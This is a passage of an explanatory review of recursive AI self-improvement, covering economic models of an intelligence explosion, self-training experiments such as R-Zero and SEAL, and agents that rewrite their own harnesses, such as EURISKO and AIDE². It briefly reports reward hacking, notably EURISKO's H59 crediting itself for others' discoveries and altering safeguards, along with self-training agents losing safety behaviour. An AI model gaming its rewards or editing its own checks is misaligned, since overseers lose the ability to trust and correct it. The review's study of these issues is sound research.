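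METR describes the calibration as "very loose" and the link from capability to research effort as its most uncertain part, which seems right. The estimate is good evidence that the feedback is no longer negligible, but much weaker evidence about whether it is above or below 1.

### If AI did all the research

Self-sustaining acceleration can occur without full automation of AI research, because it requires only that the number of human researchers stays fixed. Full automation also doesn't guarantee such acceleration.

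To see why, suppose that AI has replaced every researcher, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run models as well as to train them. When efficiency doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so research effort doubles. The two elasticities *ε*(*R*, *C*) and *ε*(*C*, *A*) then multiply to 1, and an intelligence explosion depends on whether the return to research is greater than 1. With a return of 0.8 there would be no explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow.

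Eth and Davidson examined this case in 2025 and concluded from mixed evidence that a return above 1 was possible. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, collected estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges extended below it. Ho and Whitfill also found serious problems with the data on both research inputs and results.

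Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated how large an explosion would be if AI took over all software research. They guessed there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. These guesses combine the return to research with assumptions about how much automation would speed up progress at first and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. On these estimates, the burst would be very large by historical standards but would probably end.

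AI progress could also accelerate through an economic loop, in which more capable AI earns more money and the earnings pay for chips and data that make the next model better. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop alongside the technological one. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time, within six years. So a software loop that is too weak on its own might still be strong enough in combination with others. But companies would have to build factories and power stations along the way, a much larger undertaking than letting an AI rewrite a training program.

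### Whether more thinking can replace compute

Automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips, and Aschenbrenner expects them to make up for the shortage by choosing and designing experiments better. If he is wrong, adding more automated researchers would soon achieve very little.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the title's question using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. From these they estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how far a company shifts from one to the other when their relative prices change. Compute and researchers can largely replace each other if the value is above 1, but each needs the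 other if it is below 1. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

With compute measured in the ordinary way, the estimated elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute was 2.58, which suggests that the two are good substitutes. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies studied bought much more of it per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then counted how many near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, instead of how much compute it had, because these experiments need more compute as frontier models get bigger. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies had kept spending more on them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make compute a very severe bottleneck,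 and acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI.

There is some reason to prefer the second result. Adding the size of frontier models to the calculation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if the ordinary measure of compute were the right one. But the second result also depends more heavily on poor data. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Only changes in the ratio over time affect the estimate, so a constant error would do no harm, but the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot. The ratio's level is also in dispute. Epoch AI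 later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

The disagreement is about whether experiments have to grow along with the models. Lourie and colleagues found that well-tuned small runs can predict somewhat larger ones, which is encouraging but may help only once. Whitfill and Wu allow for small experiments standing in for large ones, and show that this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion as long as the saving stays fixed. A laboratory that learned to use runs a thousandth of the size would progress faster for a while and then reach the same limit. To escape it, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs.

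### Training compute, data, people and time

A shortage of compute for training could also hold the loop back. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimated that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In other words, some of the best algorithmic ideas pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

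*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs precisely because they kept getting larger runs to work with. An AI with a fixed amount of compute would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of it.

Data raises a similar problem. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of pretraining text and better tasks for post-training. It seems that a laboratory can gain from filtering only once. Post-training data may be less of a limit because AI can help produce practice environments, as the employee at the Georgetown workshop was already using it to do.

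People remain a bottleneck as long as AI can do only some research tasks. If AI lacks research judgement and the same few people decide what to pursue, each additional copy of it adds less than the last. This is one reason the gain on tasks that AI does well overstates the gain to research as a whole.

Research takes time even when its inputs are plentiful. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to become more productive. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, build and test each improvement before trying the next. The steps of a training run must also happen in order, however many chips are available. Automated researchers must avoid repeating each other's work, but copies of one model tend to think alike. Trammell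 suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

Most growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell adds a limit on how much research effort a laboratory can use at once, which better tools can raise. If the limit rises as fast as the number of automated researchers, it makes no difference. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may come later, or automation may lift progress to a faster but steady rate. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and records instantly, but this could raise the limit in one large jump rather than continually. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually, but thinks its timing depends on this limit, which almost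 nobody has studied.

METR's researchers do not find overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks in their model, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Growth spurts and narrow gains

The loop could also be stronger than 1 for a while and then weaken. AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a growth spurt. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it by 49.5%. No further improvement to that process can cut the total by more than 50%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Progress would be rapid at first and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process.

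Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, rewriting it can at most double its speed. The gains that are easiest to check, such as AlphaEvolve's faster arithmetic, may therefore run out first, while new architectures take longer to test but leave more room for progress. In one METR experiment, agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but made little more progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of work. Human researchers' returns fell much more slowly.

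An acceleration may also be narrow, because AI only needs to get better at whatever improves AI to keep the loop going. It could improve very quickly at optimising code and doing mathematics, where programs can check the answers, while its ability to run a business or treat a patient improved at the old rate. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but add that the first could lead to the second. For example, an AI that was only good at optimisation might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

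Record scores on AI research benchmarks could come from a real feedback loop that has little effect elsewhere, or from a spurt of progress that is about to end.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar condition and adds the time that it takes for a gain to come back round. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one that epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow:

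ℛ = *χ* × *a* / *σ*

The recursive gain *a* is how much a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The closure *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach a successor. The hardening rate *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when ℛ is greater than 1 and fade when it is less than 1.

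In Burtsev's simplest model, more money, staff or compute speeds up progress without changing ℛ, because a faster laboratory also uses up its opportunities faster. So fast progress, such as a steep rise in benchmark scores, does not prove that AI is amplifying its own improvement. And a system whose ℛ has just passed 1 may look ordinary for some time.

The length of the development cycle also limits how fast gains can compound. However much research a laboratory does, an improvement can grow by a factor of at most about ℛ per cycle. If ℛ is 1.5 and a new model takes six months, a small improvement can grow at most about 2.25-fold in a year. Beyond a certain point, shortening the cycle helps more than adding researchers.

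Burtsev also simulates several futures, though he chose the parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour and has no direct measurements for most of them. In one, ℛ stays below 1, yet feedback still shortens the time to reach a very high level of capability from 96 years to 74. In another, ℛ rises slightly above 1 and falls back early on, but the system keeps the lead it gained. Within a single approach to AI, ℛ eventually falls as opportunities run out, and a new architecture or scientific idea can raise it again.

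Several laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none could alone. Suppose that two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and that each also picks up gains worth 0.4 from the other's work. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. This fits Hanson's view that innovation spreads between many projects, and someone measuring progress inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration of the whole field.

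Burtsev's closure concerns how much of a gain carries into the next model, which is distinct from how autonomous the process is. A laboratory whose staff review AI-written work quickly and accurately can carry over most of the gain, while a fully autonomous system carries over very little if its results keep failing their tests. Removing people from the loop therefore raises the reproduction number only if their replacement lets more good work through or strengthens the cycle enough in some other way to offset its errors.

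## Experiments in which a model trains on material it made itself

Small experiments can give some idea of how many rounds of improvement a real system will manage, which economic models can't. In the simplest ones, a language model writes problems, answers or both, and an evaluator scores them. A training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring output more likely, and the new model begins the next round.

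A model can learn from its own output because it often solves a problem on only some of its attempts. If three attempts in ten are right and an evaluator can pick out those three, training on them might raise the success rate to eight in ten. The new information comes from the scores, so the results depend heavily on their source.

### The early methods

STaR, the 2022 method described earlier, scores the model's answers against correct answers that people supply for every problem. SPIN, from 2024, starts with a collection of questions and reference answers, and trains the model to prefer the reference answers to those its previous version wrote. Further training adds little once the model's answers match the reference answers.

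Self-rewarding language models, also from 2024, did without the reference answers. According to *Dr. Zero* (2026), the model judges its own outputs, and training moves it towards the ones it preferred. People still supplied the first set of questions. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods like these remain tied to their starting material and may reinforce the model's existing biases.

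### Models that set their own problems

The next step was to let the model write the questions too. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model in two roles. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. As solver, it sees two of these three pieces and has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or reconstruct the program. The interpreter then checks the answer.

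The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If the solver always succeeds or always fails, the reward is zero. Otherwise it is

reward = 1 − (the solver's success rate)

so a task that the solver manages once in four attempts earns 0.75. This pushes the proposer towards tasks that are hard but possible, and the tasks get harder as the solver improves. Both roles learn from every batch, so the process has no separate rounds.

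Models specialised in code with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Training on code also improved the mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models, by 10.9 and 15.2 points. The larger gains in larger models are some evidence that stronger models are better at teaching themselves, though the comparison covers only three sizes. People supplied the pretrained model, the interpreter, the three kinds of task and the reward rules. During training, a model based on Llama 3.1 occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues took as a sign that such training needs more work on safety.

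An interpreter cannot check the answer to a mathematics problem written in words. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a majority vote instead. They start with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers each of them ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If *p* is the share of the ten answers that agree with it, the Challenger earns

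reward = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|

The Challenger's reward is highest when half the answers agree, and a penalty discourages problems worded like others in the same batch. The Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and the program keeps those on which between three and seven answers agree. It trains the Solver to give the majority answer, which nobody checks for correctness, and the next round begins.

The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The first four rows come from the *R-Zero* project page. The last comes from *R-Diverse* (2026), which ran the method for longer.

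| | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| After round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| After round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| After round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| After round 5 | 42.9 | 53.1 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and by the fifth the smaller model had lost nearly all of its gain. Training the Challenger accounted for about two-thirds of the smaller model's first-round gain, since problems from an untrained Challenger raised its score only to 44.4. For the larger model, it accounted for about a third.

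The size of the gain is also less certain than it looks. *Questioning the Questions* (2026), a later comparison, again reports a score of 49.1 for the 4-billion-parameter model after R-Zero, but reports 46.2 before it. That makes the gain 2.9 points rather than 6.5, and the difference comes entirely from the starting score.

R-Zero needs no human answers for training, but people chose mathematics as the subject, set the filter and supplied the pretrained model. They also used benchmarks with known answers to detect that the scores had started to fall. The loop's own measure is agreement among the Solver's answers, which can keep rising while accuracy falls.

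### Models that write their own updates

The systems above choose what to practise, but people designed how practice changes the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gave the model some control over that too. Its system, SEAL, receives a passage of text and writes a list of statements that follow from it, called a self-edit. A standard training program adjusts the weights using this list, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL tries five lists per passage, and the program trains the model to write more lists like the one that led to the best answers.

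A 7-billion-parameter model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone. Adding the model's own statements raised this to 39.7%, and two rounds of learning to write better statements raised it to 47.0%. With statements from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, it scored 46.3%. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, a 1-billion-parameter model chose its own training settings, such as the learning rate and how to rotate or flip the examples. Learning how to choose these settings raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%. But with settings designed by people, the model solved all of the puzzles, because Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles it could solve that way.

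SEAL is closer to recursive self-improvement than R-Zero because it gets better at producing its own training material, but the recursion is still quite limited. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit can change only the data and the settings, while the rule that turns them into new weights stays fixed. People also have to supply the passages and, during training, questions with correct answers. When the researchers kept the updated weights and moved on to new passages, the model gradually forgot the earlier ones.

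In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues removed the training program altogether in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python session. The model could read the numbers it computes internally while answering, write code to change its weights, and compare the edited version with the original on the same problems. The session blocked all ordinary training methods, so every change had to come from code the model wrote.

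The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems that the model had not seen. It only added 0.5 to one kind of setting in 48 layers of the network. The original model often failed because it never finished its answer. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. The edit made this less common, so much of the gain probably came from letting the model finish answers it could already work out. Gains of this kind can't continue once the model finishes nearly all its answers.

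Fan and colleagues ran eight sessions and report that accuracy "only rises" over them. This sounds like eight rounds of compounding improvement, but every session started again from the original weights. In five of them the model withdrew its edit or never found one worth keeping. The other three went as follows:

| Session | Gain on reserved practice problems | Gain on the 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
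| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The model saw the practice-test result in the middle column before deciding whether to submit each edit. The edit from session 2 scored best of the three on that test, so a system choosing between them by that score would have kept it and missed the larger gain on the final test. Accuracy never fell because each submitted edit replaced the previous one and the later edits happened to be better. The practice test allowed much shorter answers than the final test, which may explain why the two ranked the edits differently.

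Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights, found that it could no longer solve anything, and withdrew the changes at the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. This seems plausible, but each smaller model had only one session on its own undamaged weights.

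They also tested whether the 27-billion-parameter model could repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the copy solved nothing, and told the model only that some values were corrupted. The model compared the largest value in each matrix with the median, found one that was 1,397 times the median, and capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. This restored accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Changing only the matrix with the outlier would have restored it to 55%, so the model located the damage but lost accuracy by changing the other matrices.

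*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports an experiment closer to real recursion. Its system, SelfWrite, also lets a 27-billion-parameter model edit its weights through code, but it keeps each successful edit, and the edited model writes the next one. In each generation, eight sessions propose one edit each. A program tests the edits on 500 hidden problems and merges the best one if it beats the current model. Over five generations, the gains on these problems were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points.

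After five generations on eight chips, accuracy on a separate held-out test rose from 76.3% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The total gain on the hidden problems was larger, at 2.5 points, which is expected because the program used those same problems to pick the best of eight candidates. The third edit won by only two answers out of 2,000, which could easily be chance.

Zhang and Li write that "the editor improves together with the model it edits", but their results don't establish this. Each new editor could read the programs and scores from earlier generations, so it might have found a good edit because of those records rather than because it was a better editor. They did not run the fair test described earlier, which here would mean giving the original model the same records and the same weights to edit.

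### Judging better than generating

All these loops depend on a gap between judging and generating. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers are right, and that the judge accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. The share of right answers among those it accepts is

*p*′ = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted answers are right, and training on them should help. If the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the share of right answers is the same among the accepted answers as among all the answers, and the model has nothing to learn from the judge.

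The gap between *a* and *b* also tends to close, because training removes the mistakes that the judge can catch, and the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that it accepts. Eventually *b* is close to *a*, and progress stops even though the model still gets things wrong. Zweiger and colleagues make this objection to self-rewarding models and majority voting, calling both "fundamentally limited" by the model's current ability to evaluate.

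R-Zero's results fit this account well. A majority of ten answers is usually more reliable than a single answer, so voting gives the Solver something to learn at first. Once the Solver nearly always gives the majority answer, voting adds almost nothing. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) notes that when all the answers agree, *p* is 1 and the Challenger's reward is zero, whether the problem was easy or the Solver was consistently wrong. The paper proposes using several different solvers and rewarding the Challenger when they disagree, which added 1.34 points on average on competition mathematics.

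A better remedy may be to improve the judge as well. In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues train a judge alongside the Challenger and the Solver. Training the judge on its own judgements could reinforce its errors, so they use pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. One kind of pair matches an answer from the Challenger, which has practised only asking questions, with one from the Solver, which has practised answering them. The other kind matches an answer that the Solver wrote in a single attempt with one that the system produced by splitting the task into parts, answering each part and combining the results.

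J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and another rival began to decline after two. It also beat its rivals by an average of 8.0 points on tasks with no single correct answer. This is the strongest evidence here that the ceiling can be raised. But the judge was a model that other researchers had already trained to score answers, so the claim to have started from "zero data" is somewhat overstated. The answer treated as better in each pair is also usually, but not always, the better one. Splitting a task into parts can neglect how the parts fit together, and the Solver may gain less from splitting tasks as it improves.

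Having some human answers can also help the judge improve. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts from a limited set of problems with known answers and lets the model label the rest. Over three rounds its labels became more accurate even though it was labelling harder problems, so its errors did not compound, at least over that short period.

### Why repeated training can make a model worse

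A judge that no longer helps explains why scores level off, but not why R-Zero's scores fell. One likely cause of the fall is model collapse, the degradation of a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. If a model uses an unusual method in one answer out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 answers will omit that method about 37% of the time, and a new model trained only on such a sample would never use it. Each round can lose more of the rare material, which nothing in the loop restores.

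This can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes, because correct answers may still use fewer and fewer methods. Judging errors make it worse. If six of R-Zero's ten answers give the same wrong result, the problem passes the filter, and training makes that result more common.

*R-Diverse* suggests that a lack of variety was an important part of R-Zero's trouble. R-Zero penalises problems with similar wording, but problems worded differently can still exercise the same skill. R-Diverse, a version designed to produce more varied problems, improved in all five rounds, reaching 52.6 with the 4-billion-parameter model and 56.5 with the 8-billion one. Its advantage over R-Zero may be smaller than these scores suggest, since *Questioning the Questions* gives it only 49.8 with the smaller model, 0.7 points above R-Zero. R-Diverse's two scores with that model may come from different numbers of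 rounds.

Other systems also level off early. *π-Play* (2026), which trains models to search for information, improved them little or not at all after its second round. *RemoteZero* (2026), a system for geospatial reasoning, was close to its limit by round six. Its developers attribute the plateau mainly to the fixed pool of data, because both the model and its verifier went on improving when they kept adding new questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) also brings in something from outside the loop, using a small amount of human guidance to keep self-play from drifting and losing variety.

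Researchers disagree about exactly what goes wrong. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reports that some blame a problem-writer that learns to exploit its reward, while others blame a loss of variety in the model's reasoning. The paper itself argues that each round of training offers a limited amount to learn, and that once the model has learned it, further training mostly teaches the model to imitate itself. It also describes groups of self-training agents that gradually lost their initial safety behaviour, which a mathematics score would not show.

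Larger models may keep improving for more rounds. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round, and one with 4 billion peaked after three. But these models are far smaller than frontier models, and two or three data points are a poor guide to what a leading laboratory's model would do.

### How much an exact checker helps

Optimists about self-training can reply that exact checkers avoid much of this. When Absolute Zero runs a program, the output is correct however weak the model is. Because the model doesn't judge its own answers, it doesn't have to be better at judging than at generating, and a wrong answer can't become the standard for the next round. Lean provides the same kind of check for formal proofs. As models improve, they can attempt harder problems without needing a better checker.

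This is a good reply, and it fits the link that Chen and colleagues found between reliable evaluators and successful self-improvement. They see the same pattern in systems that revise their answers without any training. Models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning unaided, so nearly all newer systems rely on some outside signal, such as running code or looking up a source, which Chen and colleagues call "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability".

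An exact checker still leaves two problems. One is loss of variety. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites work in which training on code also made a model better and then worse, and stopping early recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The other is choosing what to train on. In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, Absolute Zero scored 3.5 points below R-Zero on mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.0 point below with the 8-billion-parameter one, even though the answers it trained on were certain to be correct and R-Zero's were not. This is probably because Absolute Zero trains on code while R-Zero trains on mathematics, the subject of the test.

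Many tasks have no exact checker. No program can settle whether an essay is clear, advice is wise or a research question deserves a month of work. AI research includes both tasks that can be checked exactly and tasks that can't. A model can practise writing fast, correct code by testing it with an interpreter, as long as the problems stay varied. To practise research judgement, however, it needs either a learned judge like J-Zero's, with its uncertainties, or the results of real experiments, which are slow and expensive.

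## Experiments in which an agent rewrites its own program

An agent can also improve without changes to its model's weights. The harness, the program around the model, controls what the model sees, which tools it can use, how many attempts it makes and which attempt it submits. The harness is ordinary code or text, so a language model can edit it. In the usual design, an agent reads the current harness and some records of how it performed, proposes a change, and runs the changed version on a set of tasks. If the score goes up, the changed version replaces the old one, and the next round starts from there.

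This needs no training run, and the idea is much older than language models.

### EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote a program called AM that explored elementary mathematics using a few hundred rules of thumb, or heuristics. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM progressed from sets to arithmetic and prime numbers, but that the share of its new concepts that were any good then fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit the number theory AM had reached. In its successor, EURISKO, he stored the heuristics in the same form as everything else the program worked on, so that heuristics could revise other heuristics.

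Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes the program revising one of its own heuristics, H12. Because H12 had often been successful, another heuristic led the program to try making it more general. EURISKO replaced an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or", but the new version was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and eventually kept two.

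EURISKO's best-known success was at Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. After about 10,000 simulated battles, it produced the fleet that won the 1981 national championship, and it won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat guided the program by reading the results each morning, encouraging promising ideas and removing mistakes. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program about 40%.

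EURISKO's larger changes to its own program usually failed. It occasionally made its code faster by replacing an equality test with a quicker one, but most such replacements introduced bugs, as did every attempt to modify its own control code. Lenat thought a large program was in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", so a random change would usually break it.

EURISKO also provided an early case of reward hacking. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, and one called H59 quickly reached 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat eventually found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could modify any safeguard he put in the program. He finally moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the system could not change.

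Language models have largely removed the problem of random changes, because they can read a program and propose a sensible edit. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It starts from a single coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, has that agent edit its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. The archive also keeps weaker versions, because one of them may lead to a better agent later. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%.

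In this system, agents from earlier rounds do the editing, so the improver changes too. Its designers assume that an agent that is better at programming will also be better at reprogramming itself. They did not let the agents change the procedure that maintains the archive and chooses parents.

Later systems relax one or the other of these choices. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants because an agent that scores well may not produce good successors. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the agents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

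### AIDE²

AIDE² applies the same idea to agents that do AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built it at Weco AI, a company that develops such agents, and describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). AIDE² consists of two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a way of scoring it, for example code that trains a model and a measure of the model's accuracy. The agent proposes one edit after another until it has spent a fixed sum of money, then submits the version it prefers.

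The outer loop works on the research agent itself. An outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one so far. The system then runs the rewritten agent on a fixed set of tasks and gives it the grade

*g*(*a*) = ( *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T ) / *T*

where *T* is the number of tasks and each *r* is the score of the solution that agent *a* submitted for one task, measured on data that the agent never saw. The rewrite replaces the current best agent only if its grade is higher. Every research agent has the same budget for a given task, so none can get a better grade by spending more. The tasks include training models, solving the kind of optimisation puzzle set in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

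The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over about two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The research agents ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, and started from a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent.

In eight days without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, beat the best grade so far, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. The production agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

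Most of the changes are ones an engineer might have made. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so it got stuck when that solution had little room to improve. The final agent alternates between five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. The original also put the full history of its attempts into most of its prompts, while the final agent uses a short summary, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run, depending on the benchmark. Some of the additions had no effect. One rule, meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck, never changed which solution it chose. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which changes produced the gains.

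They then tested four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-Bench (training models) | FML-Bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| After step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| After step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
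| Production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent is better than the starting agent on all four, so the improvement extends beyond the tasks used to select it. The gain on weather forecasting is the most surprising, because none of those tasks resembled it. Both improved agents found much the same change to the forecasting program on every attempt, while the other two agents found something comparable at most once in three. Most of the progress came early, however, and only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose between steps 47 and 85.

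The gains also carried over to other models, although they were smaller on MLE-Bench. A good harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench, for example, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the original harness and the same budget.

The comparison with the production agent is limited evidence that the final agent is better. The final agent clearly won on ALE-Bench, but the production agent did no better there than the stripped-down starting agent, so the benchmark was a weak test of what two years of engineering had achieved. The two agents performed equally well on FML-Bench, and the gap between them on MLE-Bench was only slightly larger than its standard error. WeatherBench 2 consisted of one task with three attempts per agent.

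AIDE² shows that a good research agent can improve a simpler one to roughly its own level or somewhat beyond, without anyone checking the individual changes. People still chose the tasks, wrote the scoring programs and set the budgets. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), a newsletter, described the result as beating two years of hand-tuning in a hundredth of the time. But the production agent that wrote all 99 rewrites was itself the product of that hand-tuning, so the eight-day run depended on those two years of work.

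Srikanth and colleagues do not give the total cost. Their spending limits allowed up to $875 for testing a single agent on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, and the outer loop had to grade nearly a hundred agents on its own set of tasks. The experiment cost a tiny fraction of what it takes to pretrain a frontier model, but they still found it too expensive to repeat often enough to answer the most important question about it.

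### Whether the improved agent is a better improver

The eight-day run could not test whether the improved agent is also better at improving agents, because the same production agent did the rewriting throughout. In the notation of Liu and colleagues' survey, *X* improved while *I* stayed the same, so the run was plain self-improvement.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which two different outer agents tried to further improve the agent from step 47. In three runs of 50 steps, the outer agent was the step-47 agent itself. In another three, it was the production agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively.

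The step-47 agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, while the production agent took about 40, so the step-47 agent may have been the more efficient improver. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. Both averages are also very close to the 0.778 that the original run reached, so the tasks may have left little room for a better improver to score higher. The test does suggest that the step-47 agent, which began as a stripped-down program, could do the production agent's job about as well.

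Few researchers have tested this at all. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 114 studies of AI systems that improve themselves or other systems, 90 of which describe their own system as recursive self-improvement. They distinguish claims about the product, meaning the final system, from claims about the process that made it. Among the 90 studies:

- 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing it.
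- 22% ran the whole loop more than once and tested the results outside it.
- 26 studies claimed that the improver itself had got better, but only four of these compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget.

An AI assistant did much of the reading and was too generous. In a random sample that people checked, the first two figures were 45% and 14%.

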